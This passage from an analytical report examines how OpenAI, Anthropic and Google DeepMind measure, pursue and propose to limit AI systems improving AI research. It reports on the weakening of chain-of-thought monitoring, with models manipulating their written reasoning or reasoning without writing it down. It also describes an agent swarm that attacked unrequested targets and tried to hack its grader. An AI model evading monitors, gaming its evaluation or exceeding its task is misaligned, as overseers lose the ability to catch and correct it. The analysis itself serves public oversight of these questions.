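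The dollar amounts measure use at the list prices OpenAI charges outside customers, not the company's own costs. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The success rates come closer to measuring useful work, but they depend on what people choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what people delegate. The rise overstates the gain in ability if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent, but understates it if they now trust agents with harder jobs. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of assignments to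 write code for the systems that serve models to users.

These measures don't show how much faster OpenAI's research is going, as OpenAI acknowledges. It expects bottlenecks, including limited computing power, to keep the pace of progress behind them. If coding takes up half of a project and becomes ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% as long as before, which is less than a doubling of speed. In August, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power by then, so agents can't explain the whole increase. The clearest sign OpenAI gives that agents help is a small one. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

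Measuring the models themselves is more informative. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. That is about 17% faster. The time agents worked for each researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. The comparison is rough, since the two estimates cover different periods and a model released in the autumn uses ideas from months earlier. Even so, it gives no sign that progress has sped up nearly as much as the use of agents has grown.

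The November report also contains some evidence about where research ideas come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers in pretraining (the first stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, as Infobae reports. Another said that the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. These are recollections from a few people, but they concern coming up with ideas, the part of research that the 2028 goal depends on most, and one interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in it for long.

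### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gives three public benefits as reasons for automating AI research. Automation could make advanced AI cheaper so that more people can use it, help solve alignment, and produce defences against dangerous AI, for example by securing critical infrastructure.

Altman and Pachocki write that OpenAI will need AI systems to work alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment. This is hard to reconcile with the order Altman proposed in 2025, which put solving alignment first. If solving alignment requires a capable AI researcher, OpenAI has to build and rely on one while alignment is still unsolved. The plan can work only if people can check the system's safety research without trusting the system. Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic suggests that people can do this where a good test exists, but nobody has such a test for many of the harder problems.

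Pachocki (2026) gives a fourth reason in *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI published on the same day as its September figures. He says that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He writes that the company could make its models better at mathematical research, but doesn't prioritise this because RSI and automated alignment research are more urgent. The argument about keeping the lead would apply however the public benefits turned out. Pachocki does not claim that faster research is good for the world, and says he is only describing where the current path leads, not endorsing a great acceleration as the right collective choice.

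### OpenAI's reservations

OpenAI is unusually frank about its reservations for a company pursuing this goal. It admits that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely, and says the benefits of automated research do not mean it should pursue rapid RSI. If it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, it says it will respond appropriately, which could mean slowing or stopping the development or deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. In November it added that its reports on research acceleration "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI".

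Pachocki explains why supervision may get harder just as OpenAI comes to depend on it. Today's most capable models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan, and a monitor can read the steps and catch it. Pachocki calls this approach the company's primary bet for checking whether alignment training has worked, but reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less.

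He gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary it wants to keep between the two. Models are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that read a model's internal activity as well as its words. But he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. This is the essay's most important technical point for the 2028 goal, because "under human supervision" means little if supervisors cannot tell what the system is trying to do.

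He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until auditors, governments or international bodies enforce shared safety standards. That April, at the launch of GPT-5.5, he had told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and that extremely significant improvements would follow in the medium term, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Both statements can be sincere, since someone can expect rapid progress and fear it. But they suggest that his emphasis varies with the occasion, so his warnings are better evidence of what he thinks than of what OpenAI will do.

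OpenAI also wants a law requiring it and other companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly, a call it repeated in November. Such a law would let outsiders compare companies and make it harder for a company to announce a milestone using criteria it chose itself, but it would not stop any company from reaching RSI. Lawmakers would also need to choose the measures carefully, since a company could otherwise comply by reporting agent hours and spending, which are poor measures of progress.

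### What the words rule out

OpenAI's statements do poorly on the first of the six questions, what a rule excludes. The words "unacceptable", "sufficiently" and "appropriately" leave the judgement to the company, and an outsider could not say which experiment they forbid. The statement that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy only describes the present. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want" comes closer to a refusal, but a laboratory could automate all but a few decisions and still be consistent with it. OpenAI's statement that its reports do not signal an intention to pursue full RSI doesn't exclude full RSI either. Its safety framework has more specific thresholds for self-improvement, and The Random Archivist writes that the company has placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the "High" level.

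The second question is what starts or lifts the rule. OpenAI names two conditions that would be demanding if it defined them. It says that whether and how to go on towards RSI must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on "informed democratic choices". Taken literally, the second condition would give the public a veto, but OpenAI names no vote, institution or procedure through which the public could use it, and the work continues in the meantime. Altman and Pachocki call for an international organisation that could slow frontier development, which would be such an institution if governments created it. Pachocki also writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This commitment does not depend on rivals doing the same, though OpenAI decides when the need arises. OpenAI has set a deadline for the automated researcher, but none of these statements includes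 a date or a test for the alignment work that is supposed to make it safe.

OpenAI's answer to the third question, on scope, is better. Its promise to slow or stop covers development as well as deployment, so it reaches the internal research where one model helps to build the next. OpenAI also made the promise for the whole company, not a single division. The weakness is that the promise applies to systems OpenAI cannot safeguard, not to the whole research programme. In August, OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra. Over the following week, its other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra gave up in the training work OpenAI analysed. OpenAI itself concluded that any discussion of the pace of AI should also cover what happens to the computing power that a restriction frees.

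## Anthropic's reports on AI building AI and its calls to slow down

Anthropic has set no date for an automated AI researcher, but it has reported in detail how much of its development work Claude already does. Since June 2026 it has also called with growing urgency for ways to slow that work down. Its own commitments have become more specific. In June it expected to join a pause if others did, and by the end of November it had adopted the 14-day wait before using a new model in research.

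### The evidence from inside the company

Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote *When AI builds itself*, the June report in which Anthropic set out most of its evidence. They use the strict definition of RSI, which Claude does not yet meet, but argue that Claude has taken over so much of the work of building models that full RSI could come soon.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared software). Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. Anthropic thinks 80% is an underestimate because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software automatically generated some of the remaining code. By September the figure was over 90%, according to Anthropic's share offering filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans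 to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic writes that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it is based on lines of code, not their quality. Some of the extra code went into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

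In March, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The steepest rise comes from a test that Anthropic repeats for every model it releases. Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speed-up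 depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows a large improvement in under a year on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

Anthropic relies largely on Claude's own assessments of quality. Another Claude model judged that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so this is a real gain, although the reviewer would also have missed most of them.

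Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research even if people still choose the problems, which could be seen as the part that matters. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, it says. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems, each researcher could steer far more work than before. This is a good argument that progress will speed up, but a weaker one that AI will build its successor alone, because AI would then have to choose the problems too. On that point, Anthropic offers only its small test of next steps in research sessions and the suggestion that judgement may be one more thing models fail at for a while and then learn.

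### Three futures and a conditional pause

Anthropic describes three ways the trend could go. First, progress might stall because larger models bring diminishing returns, because giving AI research judgement requires a new idea, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since nothing it can measure has levelled off yet. Second, AI might do most of the development while people still set directions and judge results, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks this will probably happen. Third, AI might reach full recursive self-improvement. The supply of compute would then determine how fast progress goes, and people would mostly oversee a "virtual lab" of AI systems.

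In the future Anthropic considers most likely, people would still decide what to build, which is compatible with its pro-human claim. But that future differs from full RSI only in that AI does not yet choose research directions well enough, and Anthropic is training models that may learn to do so. The June report contains no rule that would keep people in charge of those choices once AI could make them.

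Anthropic writes that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers could verify that others around the world had really stopped or slowed, and if the others at or near the frontier did so. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Each would also need to check on the rest, because a laboratory that carried on in secret could take the lead. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that arms-control treaties relied on inspection systems and trust that took decades to build.

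This commits Anthropic to very little. The word "expect" makes the sentence a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour, and the conditions depend on rivals and governments, so the company could continue at full speed for years without breaking its word. Anthropic can influence one condition, verification, and said it would research and help build the systems needed for it.

### The R&D Automation Index

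In September Anthropic began publishing figures on its use of AI in research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the work AI does, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic calls the first measure its R&D Automation Index.

The index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, on which Claude "leads" the work at level 4. The word suggests more control than Claude has, because a person still decides what the work is for. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Claude at least collaborated (level 3) on more than 90% of the work, and that no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5, where AI works without people.

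To build the index, Anthropic had its own models rate internal records, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack. The exact share is hard to trust because a model might credit Claude with too much, and a decision that two people reach in conversation may leave no record to rate. The rise is more reliable if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, but it is still easy to misread. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 when the person stops directing each part and starts supervising the whole. Many tasks could make that move in a few months because staff had come to trust Claude with more, without any sudden jump in what it could do.

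In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, this comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions.

Anthropic also gave figures for safety research, which it hopes automation will speed up. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute that the company used for AI research, and about 12% of the compute used for the AI-driven part of that research. These small shares do not prove neglect, because safety work may need less compute than training large models.

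### How much faster research is going

None of these measures shows how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, which METR tried to estimate in the study that Anthropic commissioned. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. An earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose when the calculation included recent models that Anthropic was using internally, so the public models alone understate the change.

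The gains are smaller on measures closer to overall progress. Mythos Preview made one training program 52 times as fast, engineers merged eight times as much code, research staff thought they produced four times as much, and the models improved about twice as fast. These numbers measure different things over different periods, but their order fits Amdahl's law. Even a doubling would fit two years of progress into one.

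METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but not confident about how long the acceleration will last.

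### What Kaplan and Clark expect

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told The Guardian in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves. He thought this could bring great benefits or be the moment when people lose control. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028.

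Clark's forecast is bolder than the one in the report he co-wrote a month later, which was that people would probably keep setting research directions. Both can be right if that arrangement lasts only a year or two. If Clark thinks full RSI is more likely than not by the end of 2028, Anthropic has little time to decide what it would refuse to do. Kaplan said the choice was humanity's, but neither he nor Clark said how humanity would make it or what Anthropic would do in the meantime.

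### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Anthropic's strongest call for restraint came in September, when its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

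Amodei's other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

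1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices, including during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while allowing for the risk of secret cheating.

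Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Embedded evaluators do not slow anything down, so the company gave up far less than it would have in a slowdown. But Amodei presents the step as the way to verify any later agreement on pace, and the June report listed such verification as one of the conditions for a pause. OpenAI promised to take the same step. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, both companies have in practice given evaluators less access than employees get, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

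The other two steps depend on governments, and the first responses were hostile. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. China's Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

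Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his other priorities as better day-to-day security and monitoring, research into what happens inside models, and better tests. He also favoured checkpoints, where a developer whose model had reached a certain level of ability would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further.

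### From a year or two to 14 days

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned these ideas into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, host embedded evaluators, obey a speed limit meant to prevent full RSI, and meet safety thresholds before advancing. The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a new frontier model may not help improve its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the chain of models improving models and give people time to study each one.

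He suggested that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's experimental wait lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He likens the industry to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who needs to stop but only slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

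Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once RSI takes off. On that assumption, the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between a year and a year and a half. That is close to the extra time Amodei asked for in September, and might be enough to matter. Anthropic's rule, with waits of 14 days, would add 84 days at most. Häggström does call it "a first small step".

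Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and that AI could bring benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

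### The dispute over handing power to AI

Anthropic also had to defend its pro-human claim directly. On 25 November Axios reported that many people inside the company believed humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei called it absurd to attribute such a view to him. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his post, in which he argued that supporters of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, but that people should not give up self-determination in exchange even if those supporters were right. He applied the same argument to government by AI.

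The Straits Times reported the denial alongside two earlier remarks. In a February interview with The New York Times, Amodei said that people would want to hand decisions over to AI where lives or safety were at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and give orders to people. Neither remark contradicts his denial, since the first is about particular kinds of decisions and the second is a forecast. He can expect AI to direct a lot of work without wanting it to govern.

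Amodei himself drew much the same distinction, between AI "running the world" and AI driving a car or designing a drug. But Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the two are getting harder to separate. They are hardest to separate in AI research, because an AI system that designs its successors would help determine how much control people had over later systems, even though it governs nobody.

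His position on RSI hardened within a week. On 25 November he wrote only that "we may want limits" on it and that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another by itself. On 30 November he called full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He had also accused unnamed chief executives of repeating that AI should be "just a tool" without changing anything in their products. This amounts to accusing them of branding, and it is fair to test Anthropic's claims in the same way.

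### Who bears the cost

Anthropic is speeding up the process it warns about. Thezvi attributes this to the company's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a good safety practice and uses it to win staff and customers, which pushes rivals to copy it. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In thezvi's view, Anthropic therefore has to race towards superintelligence, and its rivals race harder in response.

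Some critics think Anthropic's warnings serve its financial interests. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. According to Alberto, some readers took the essay for marketing. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let established companies keep newcomers out. Together, the critics accuse Anthropic of profiting from fast research while the public bears the risk and other companies bear the cost of regulation.

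Anthropic answered part of this in June, when it wrote that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would change who leads the race without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Amodei has since said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that stopped alone for a year would almost certainly lose its lead.

The reply is a reasonable defence against a demand to stop altogether, but it is much less convincing as a reason for Anthropic to take no steps on its own. Anthropic no longer treats it as such a reason. It paused some of its riskier training environments in August and later delayed its next model. The reply also depends on the assumption that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead than with a rival, which critics doubt.

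The charge that the burden would fall on others is weaker against the waiting period. Anthropic's version applies to models that advance the frontier. If Congress adopted the same wording, the rule would affect the leading companies first, including Anthropic, and might not affect a start-up with an older or smaller model at all. It could hurt Anthropic more than most of its competitors, though it would also stop its closest competitors from using their own new models to race ahead.

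### What the words exclude

Anthropic's 14-day wait does better on the first of the six questions than anything in OpenAI's statements. It applies to a specific act, using a newly trained model in research to make future models more capable, and an evaluator with access to the company's records could check whether that had happened. The wording still leaves some room for judgment, because Anthropic decides whether a model "advances the frontier" and somebody has to decide which projects fall under the exemption for safety research. Those projects can be hard to identify, since the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment worked on alignment with methods that would also serve capability research.

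Amodei's rejection of full RSI sounds broader but rules out less. It is a judgement about what companies should do, not a promise, and it would still allow a laboratory where a person approved one plan a year. He also says today's AI cannot achieve full RSI, so Anthropic gives up nothing for now by rejecting it.

The 14-day wait ends when the time is up, and the June pause would begin only if rivals joined in. A third statement depends on neither time nor rivals: Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is the closest his essays come to a true limit, but it applies only if Anthropic changes its mind about whether it can build AI safely. As thezvi objects, Amodei does not explain why he believes it can or how he would find out that it could not. Anthropic's safety framework once included a firmer promise to pause if safeguards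 were inadequate, but the company dropped it in a February 2026 rewrite.

There is already some reason to want an outside judge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a company and its evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a written threshold, they could disagree much more about whether the company has stopped believing in its own safety.

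Anthropic's best answer is to the third question, on scope. The wait applies to research inside the company, where models help to build their successors, and Amodei announced it for Anthropic as a whole. Its main gap is that it restricts only the newest model, so the previous one can continue capability research during those 14 days. In August, such models were already leading a quarter of the work.

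## Google DeepMind's statements on AI that speeds up AI research

Google DeepMind appears to have published neither a target date like OpenAI's nor a waiting period like Anthropic's, so its position has to be inferred from interviews, essays and the systems it has built. The most direct statement came at the end of November 2026, when the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improving AI had contributed to the company's latest models. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also said that Google would never completely give up human supervision, for fear of losing control of a superintelligence.

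Kavukcuoglu had run the laboratory only since August, when co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up daily control to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Many of the earlier statements come from Hassabis.

### Models that keep learning

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said Google was looking into models that keep learning "out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. The numbers inside today's models mostly stay fixed after training until the developer trains the models again. According to fasterplease's *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, Hassabis has also listed continual learning among the "one or two more big breakthroughs" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may still need. The work is therefore an important part of Google DeepMind's plans.

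A model that learns from experience does not necessarily design a successor, although Axios called such learning recursive self-improvement. It could still be harder to regulate than a model that does design one. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when training ends, so it would never begin for a model that never stops learning. A model that a tester approved in March might also behave differently by June.

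Google DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go in 2017, but Hassabis said that a computer can easily check whether a chess move is legal, while the real world is "way messier". He was more cautious than Amodei when the two appeared together at Davos. dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) records that Amodei expected AI's skill at coding and research to create a self-improvement loop, with systems at the level of Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, and thought the natural sciences would be harder for AI than coding or mathematics.

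By May he sounded more urgent. He closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". When Axios asked about RSI, he replied, "All the leading labs are quite focused on that." He expected "clear gains in terms of speed of your research", but also "risks with that type of system". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* does not report which risks he meant. So far he saw "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents made engineers much more productive.

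Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he used "singularity" for "the era that we're in". The remark was not a claim that Gemini, Google's main family of models, was building its own successors. He told Axios that he had chosen provocative terms partly to make governments and economists prepare.

### How AlphaEvolve works

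Google DeepMind had a working example of AI improving AI before any of these interviews. AlphaEvolve, which it presented in May 2025, is an agent built on Gemini that searches for better algorithms. One of its targets was a kernel, a small low-level program that tells a chip how to carry out a calculation. This kernel multiplied matrices, which are large tables of numbers, during Gemini's training. The search goes roughly as follows:

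1. Engineers choose a program to improve and supply an automatic test. For a kernel, the test can check that the answers are still correct and time the calculation.
2. Gemini reads the program and proposes changed versions of it.
3. The test runs each version and gives it a score, and the system discards those that fail.
4. The best versions go back to Gemini as material for the next round of changes.

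The method resembles breeding, in that Gemini proposes variations and a test determines which ones are kept. It can still work if most of the proposals are bad, because a bad proposal wastes only the time it takes to test it.

Google said that AlphaEvolve improved the kernel by 23% and so cut Gemini's training time by about 1%, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. The gap between the two figures is another case of Amdahl's law. If the kernel became 23% faster, it took about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving implies that it had accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. On a three-month training run, 1% is just under a day. Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its data-centre infrastructure and hardware design, where even a small percentage can be worth a lot of money at Google's size.

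Gemini helped speed up its own training, which is a real loop but a bounded form of self-improvement. AlphaEvolve rewrites the program that engineers give it and doesn't change the model doing the rewriting. A faster kernel by itself produces the same model sooner, although Google can use the saved time for more training. The hardware also limits how fast any kernel can run. Google would need about 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. A later Gemini might find better programs, but people have to train that model and connect it to AlphaEvolve.

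These limits come from the method and how engineers use it, not from a promise by Google. Somebody with a reliable automatic test for "a better language model" could use the same procedure to search for whole training recipes. That would be expensive, since each candidate might need its own training run, and a test that misses important faults would select for models that have them. According to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, Genewein's essay on what follows AGI also says that self-improvement can stall where evaluation methods are unreliable. The same problem prompted Hassabis's comparison of chess with the real world.

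The technical boundary can also move without a deliberate decision. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* says that designing new algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs in AI development until AlphaEvolve began doing it.

### What followed in 2026

Google DeepMind researchers have since worked on reducing the cost of testing. Their Dream-RSI system builds simulators from the records of an AI agent's earlier explorations. Agents can then try thousands of search strategies in a simulator without repeating every expensive experiment, Playtech.ro reports. The system can use the records of a successful search to build another simulator. A simulator built from past searches may be wrong about anything those searches never tried, so a strategy that does well in it still has to be tested in a real experiment.

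In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a member of Google DeepMind's technical staff, said on a podcast that the company was already seeing a feedback loop in which AI helped build better AI. He cited new versions of Gemini arriving only weeks apart as a sign of this. He also hoped the effect would show in Gemini 4, which he described as the company's largest and most ambitious pretraining run. The pace of releases is weak evidence, since a company can also release models more often by making each improvement smaller or by using more staff and chips.

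Kavukcuoglu's November interview seemed to bear out Kilpatrick's hope. By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and he credited advances in RSI with part of their improvement and with the faster releases. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he did not quantify the effect or show that Gemini could develop its successor alone. Xataka adds that he attributed much of the gain to investments made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change. His account is plausible given what OpenAI and Anthropic report, but outsiders cannot use it to separate AI's contribution from that of people, money and chips.

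Other laboratories have the same problem. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that several frontier laboratories report AI writing most of their new code. However, they find no systematic reporting of how much research AI does, how much compute AI-directed experiments use, or how many improvements began as an AI system's idea. A laboratory's share of AI-written code can't replace these measures, because AI can write nearly all of a program even when every idea in it came from a person. Sarma and colleagues also say that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

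### Self-improvement as a reason to invest

At the start of August, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, told a summit at the University of California, Berkeley, that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was a "key part of the investment thesis", according to The Information, which first reported the remark. He was discussing what would have to happen to justify the AI industry's spending on data centres and chips.

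According to Sina Finance's *Google DeepMind executive* (2026), he saw an early form of RSI in models that help to design parts of other models, much as people once used steam engines to make the next generation of steam engines. He did not claim that anyone had achieved true RSI, but he thought it would probably arrive within a few years and that betting against it would be unwise. At the same event, his colleague Oriol Vinyals expected it in 2027 or 2028. This is the most specific date anyone at Google DeepMind has given, but it is one researcher's forecast and does not commit the company.

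Sekhon also admitted that AI's present revenue could not justify the spending. The Next Web reports that he warned of a possible "air pocket", in which the money is spent but the expected income arrives late. Alphabet alone expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Xataka reports that fear of this plan cut Alphabet's market value by half a trillion dollars in one day in the autumn.

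If investors are counting on RSI, a limit on RSI costs them money. If Google forbade its agents next year to design training methods for new models, then by Sekhon's reasoning the expected return on data centres it had already built would fall, and its executives would have to defend that to shareholders. The cost would grow with every data centre built on the same reasoning. Pachocki argues that OpenAI must pursue RSI to stay at the frontier, which is a similar pressure. Rivals could remove that pressure by agreeing to stop too, but their agreement would not recover the investors' money.

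The argument has weak points. Sekhon called RSI only part of the thesis, and he was talking about the whole industry. Google can use the same data centres for its cloud customers and ordinary AI products. It also may not need RSI to reach superintelligence. Genewein describes three other routes: larger models trained on more data, new technical approaches, and very large groups of cooperating agents. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), he thinks running human-level agents faster and in greater numbers might be enough for some forms of superintelligence.

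The kind of limit also matters. A permanent ban would remove RSI from the investment case, while a rule that lasted until Google had adequate safeguards would only delay the return. A delay would still cost Google money, because chips go out of date. If a chip stays useful for five years, a one-year wait takes away a fifth of the time in which RSI could help pay for it. A company with Google's investments therefore has a reason to prefer short or conditional limits to permanent ones. This is only an incentive, however, and Sekhon did not say that Google would refuse a limit of any kind.

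When Jasjeet Sekhon joined in March, he said he believed Google DeepMind was the laboratory best placed "to develop AGI safely to empower humans", according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind appoints Bridgewater AI head Jasjeet Sekhon as Chief Strategy Officer*. This pro-human claim is compatible with his investment case unless making recursive self-improvement safe takes longer than investors are willing to wait.

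### A standards body and a coordinated slowdown

Hassabis had written in a July essay that the world would need "robust safeguards to maintain control" of recursively self-improving systems, as Business Today's *‘We're entering a new age’* reports. His main proposal for dealing with such pressures was an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the US financial industry's federally supervised self-regulator. AI companies would largely pay for it.

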